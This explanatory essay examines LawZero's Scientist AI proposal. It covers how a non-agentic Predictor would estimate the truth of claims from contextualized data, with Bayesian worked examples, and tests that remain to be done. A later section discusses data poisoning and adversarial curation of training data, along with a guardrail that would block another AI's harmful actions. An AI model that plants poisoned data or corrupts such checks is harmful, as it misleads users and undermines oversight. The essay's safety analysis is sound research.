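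Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", with a probability of 0.05. The Predictor is meant to be non-agentic, meaning it has no goals of its own. Its training never rewards it for what happens after people see its answers, so it has no incentive to please them. Separate software decides what to do with the answers, such as whether to block a dangerous action by another AI.

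### From a textbook sentence to a probability

Suppose such a system had existed in the 1950s and been trained on a textbook with the sentence "Human cells have 48 chromosomes". A process called contextualization would record the sentence as a communication act, labelled with the author, the book and the year. That record would be true even though the claim is false. Only measurements, computations and proofs enter the data as facts.

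Next, a component called the Explainer proposes unobserved statements that might account for the record, such as that the author copied an older textbook. The Explainer must also propose the claim itself, that human cells have 48 chromosomes, and this becomes a latent truth variable. The Predictor estimates a probability for each proposed statement, and training adjusts those estimates so that together they account better for the records. The Predictor is therefore trained to estimate whether claims are true even in subjects where the data contain no facts.

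Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor's answers to approach those given by Bayes' rule. In principle, every possible causal model of the world starts with a prior probability, which rises or falls according to how well the model predicts the records. A user could then ask whether a 1955 textbook would give the number of chromosomes in human cells as 48, and separately whether that number is correct. The interviewer Robert Wiblin summarises the change as replacing "What would a human say next?" with "What is probably true?" In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares the system to a psychologist, who "can study a sociopath without acting like one".

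### Why a true fact might win

A published theory is also only a communication act, so the Predictor doesn't have to accept the current consensus. It should weigh competing theories by how well they fit the direct observations.

Many subjects have few direct observations, and for those Bengio and colleagues rely on an assumption they call factual latent dominance. They expect that, with enough data, the most probable models will explain what people say largely through facts about the world, because such facts usually cause people's beliefs. If a compound is poisonous, that one fact explains warning labels, hospital reports and detective stories in many languages. A model without it would need a separate explanation for each, which would make its description longer, and the suggested prior favours models with shorter descriptions.

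They make a similar argument about meaning. The words "the compound is poisonous" name the latent truth variable and also appear in what people say, so learning one meaning for both uses is the most compact way to represent the data. If the variable meant something else, it would fit the paraphrases, translations, measurements and logical consequences less well.

This reasoning is convincing when errors are scattered. If a hundred authors are wrong in a hundred different ways, no single falsehood explains them all. The reasoning can also account for copying, because the Predictor can explain a thousand gazettes as reprints of one traveller's figure.

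But the existence of a common misconception is itself a fact about the world. If everybody has heard a song that calls the emperor a giant, that single fact can explain a billion statements that he is one, just as his being a giant would. So the Predictor can infer the wrong fact even when factual latent dominance holds.

### A subject with measurements

Suppose the Predictor starts with odds of 10:1 that humans have 48 chromosomes, against the alternative that they have 46 but biologists expect to count 48. More textbooks that say 48 don't change these odds, because authors would write 48 in either case.

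Somebody then enters counts from a new way of preparing cells, which consistently show 46 chromosomes. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the preparation makes every cell appear to have two chromosomes too few, and that it is otherwise reliable. The probability of these counts is then 95% if the true number is 46 and 5% if it is 48. This likelihood ratio of 19 moves the odds to 1.9:1 in favour of 46, a probability of 66%. Counting more cells prepared in the same way does not change this probability, but the same result from a second preparation with unrelated flaws raises it to 97%.

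The design works well here. Two sets of measurements outweigh any number of textbooks. If 48 is wrong, the textbook authors probably relied on a common source or expectation, which gives the Predictor a reason to trust the textbooks less on other claims they share that nobody has measured.

### A subject with testimony alone

The data on the emperor's height contain only statements that he is a giant. Suppose one man in a thousand is a giant, and everyone would call the emperor a giant either if he were one or if a false song about his height had spread. The probability that he is a giant then depends on how often such songs arise about emperors of ordinary height.

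| Ordinary emperors with a false song | Probability that this emperor is a giant |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 95% |

Neither more statements about this emperor nor a preference for short descriptions can show which row is right, so the answer depends on the prior.

The Predictor might estimate how often false songs arise by checking songs about other emperors against measurements of their armour or skeletons. This is the best argument for the design in subjects like this one, because the source and date attached to each record help the Predictor find comparable cases. But the other emperors help only if their songs arose in much the same way, and the number of measured emperors needed depends on how many separate causes of error there are.

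With an answer of 50%, the user would at least know to be cautious, whereas 95% could be badly misleading. Bengio and colleagues define an accurate Predictor as one that comes close to the Bayesian answer, interprets statements as intended and is rarely more confident than that answer warrants. A Predictor could meet this definition and still answer 95% when the emperor is of ordinary height. According to the summary of Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, "When such a system expresses high confidence, we can trust it." This claim is too strong for subjects where testimony is the only evidence, unless the prior already gives shared errors the right weight.

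The latent truth variable could also come to mean "people generally believe this" instead of "this is true", since the two may predict the same records in these subjects. Developers can correct this only where they can observe the answer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains that they can train a system to be truthful in such cases by rewarding true answers and penalising false ones. The paper distinguishes truthfulness, saying what is true, from honesty, saying what one believes to be true. Scientist AI aims at honesty, and an honest answer can still repeat an error that many sources share.

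Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to learn what "true" means from measured subjects and apply that meaning to unmeasured ones. This is plausible because the same language covers both, but they present it as a premise that needs testing.

### Who decides what counts as a fact?

Some of the published examples of facts are looser than the strict rule for admitting them. LawZero's examples include "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer", which is a conclusion from many studies. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun", and they allow designers of the contextualization process to assign factual meaning to some scientific statements.

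Both examples are true. But designers in 1950 might have entered "humans have 48 chromosomes" as a fact, and designers in the early 1990s might have done the same with "hormones protect the heart." The system would then have treated the consensus as true by definition, which it is supposed to prevent.

Even an ordinary measurement usually comes from somebody's report. Another of LawZero's factual statements is that the average temperature in Zagreb in 2024 was 55.9°F. Somebody had to place the thermometers, average the readings and publish the result, and a mistake at any stage would lead to a false statement being recorded as fact.

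A falsehood recorded as fact does more damage than one recorded as someone's claim. The formal model assumes that contextualization lets in only true records, so it treats each one as certain. Later evidence therefore can't lower the probability of a recorded fact, as it could for a latent truth variable at 99.9%. The paper describes future training data as the old data with new records added, so a false fact would stay until somebody removed it. Bengio and colleagues expect rare errors of this kind and recommend checks on data quality and more cautious answers where safety is at stake.

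False claims recorded as facts can also make good sources look bad. Suppose half of all sources are good, meaning they are right 90% of the time, the other half are guessing, and three false claims enter the data as facts. The Predictor will then assign odds of about 6:1 that a source that repeated all three is good, and 125:1 that a source that correctly denied all three is guessing. If the two sources disagree about a fourth claim that is as likely to be true as false, the Predictor will give the first source's answer a probability of 84%.

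The contaminated swabs in Germany suggest that measurements could be recorded more carefully. Each swab did carry the same woman's DNA, but she had not been at the scenes. If only the DNA result is recorded as a fact, contamination remains a possible explanation. The Predictor would also need data on which factory the swabs came from, but the paper's definition of contextualized data requires details of the source only for communication acts.

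When there is doubt, recording a measurement as a communication act weakens the evidence only slightly. Suppose a test is always positive if a claim is true and positive 5% of the time if it is false, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 20. If 2% of the time the laboratory reports a coin toss instead of the test result, the ratio falls only to about 17. But if every record were a communication act, the Predictor would have only testimony from which to learn how reliable laboratories are.

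### Assumptions and objections

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian answer can be mistaken if the prior is bad, the data are insufficient or the set of possible models is wrong. They set out what contextualization must achieve but haven't completed an algorithm that does it. They also assume that a growing dataset will eventually reveal as much about the causal structure of the world as all possible observations could. That assumption is about general causes, so it could hold even if the data never establish a particular fact, such as one man's height.

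The data must also not be adversarially curated, meaning that nobody has chosen them to make the finished system have a particular effect. Bengio and colleagues think such an attack would be difficult, and leave it outside their analysis.

Bengio and colleagues expect some protection against ordinary data poisoning, because a planted article is evidence only that some source published it. The article may exist because its claim is true, or for another reason, such as a propaganda campaign. Considering both explanations should help when the campaign leaves traces, such as identical wording on 150 websites. But if the wording varies and those websites are the only sources on whether an army has captured a village, the Predictor may need a satellite photograph to determine whether it has. Bengio and colleagues accept that their argument doesn't rule out attacks that systematically affect the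 training data or the contextualization process.

The essay *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that data about which things occur together can never yield the correct causal model without causal assumptions or actions. The hormone studies illustrate this, since women who took hormones did have less heart disease. The objection is weaker if the data include past experiments, such as the trials that corrected the studies' conclusion. The Predictor can't run a missing experiment, but the design allows people or separate software to collect new evidence and add it later.

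### Tests that remain to be done

Bengio and colleagues suggest comparing the Predictor's answers about whether a claim is true with its answers about whether people make the claim. They also suggest rephrasing and translating questions to look for contradictions. These tests could show that the Predictor has confused truth with popularity. They are less likely to expose a sincere misconception, because people who share one usually express it consistently in any wording. Krestnikov's small models showed no bias toward the truth over a consistent false rule, and labelling every solution "someone wrote this" would not have shown which solutions were right.

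In late November 2026, LawZero's *Research* page presented one experimental study, on a different topic. The researchers disturbed the internal activity of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models processed a sentence, then asked the models which sentence it was. The models could easily identify it, often with perfect accuracy. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that estimates whether another AI's actions would cause harm.

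A more direct test of contextualization would use records from before 1956, when biologists corrected the chromosome count. Researchers could include measurements for some subjects, withhold them for others, and compare the Predictor's probabilities with what people know now. They would have to train it from scratch, because an existing language model might already have learned the correct number of chromosomes and could bring in shared errors on other subjects from its training text. Bengio and colleagues suggest building on an existing model in early experiments, though they don't plan to do so for the finished Predictor.
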